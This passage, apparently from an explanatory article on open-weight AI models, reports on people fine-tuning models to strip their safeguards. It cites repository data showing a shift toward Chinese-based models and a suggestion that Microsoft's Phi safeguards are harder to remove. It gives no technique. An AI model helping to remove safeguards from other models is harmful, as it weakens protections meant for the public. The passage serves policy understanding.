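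People who modify models switch from one developer's models to another's. Models based on Chinese ones rose from 1 percent of new repositories in 10a Labs' data in early 2024 to 55 percent in the second quarter of 2025, and have since stayed near half. 10a Labs attributes the change to availability rather than a preference for Chinese models. In Sokhansanj's data, the share of models based on Microsoft's Phi fell from 3.5 to 1.4 percent. Sokhansanj suggests that Phi's safeguards may be harder to remove, although Phi may just have been less popular. If Sokhansanj is right, Microsoft's safeguards protected Phi, but people modified other developers' models instead.

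A developer may also have good commercial reasons to decline. Sharma quotes a description of Chinese open models in Malaysia as "something you can control". Governments and companies choose open weights partly because they can adapt them without permission. A safeguard that made fine-tuning difficult would reduce that appeal.
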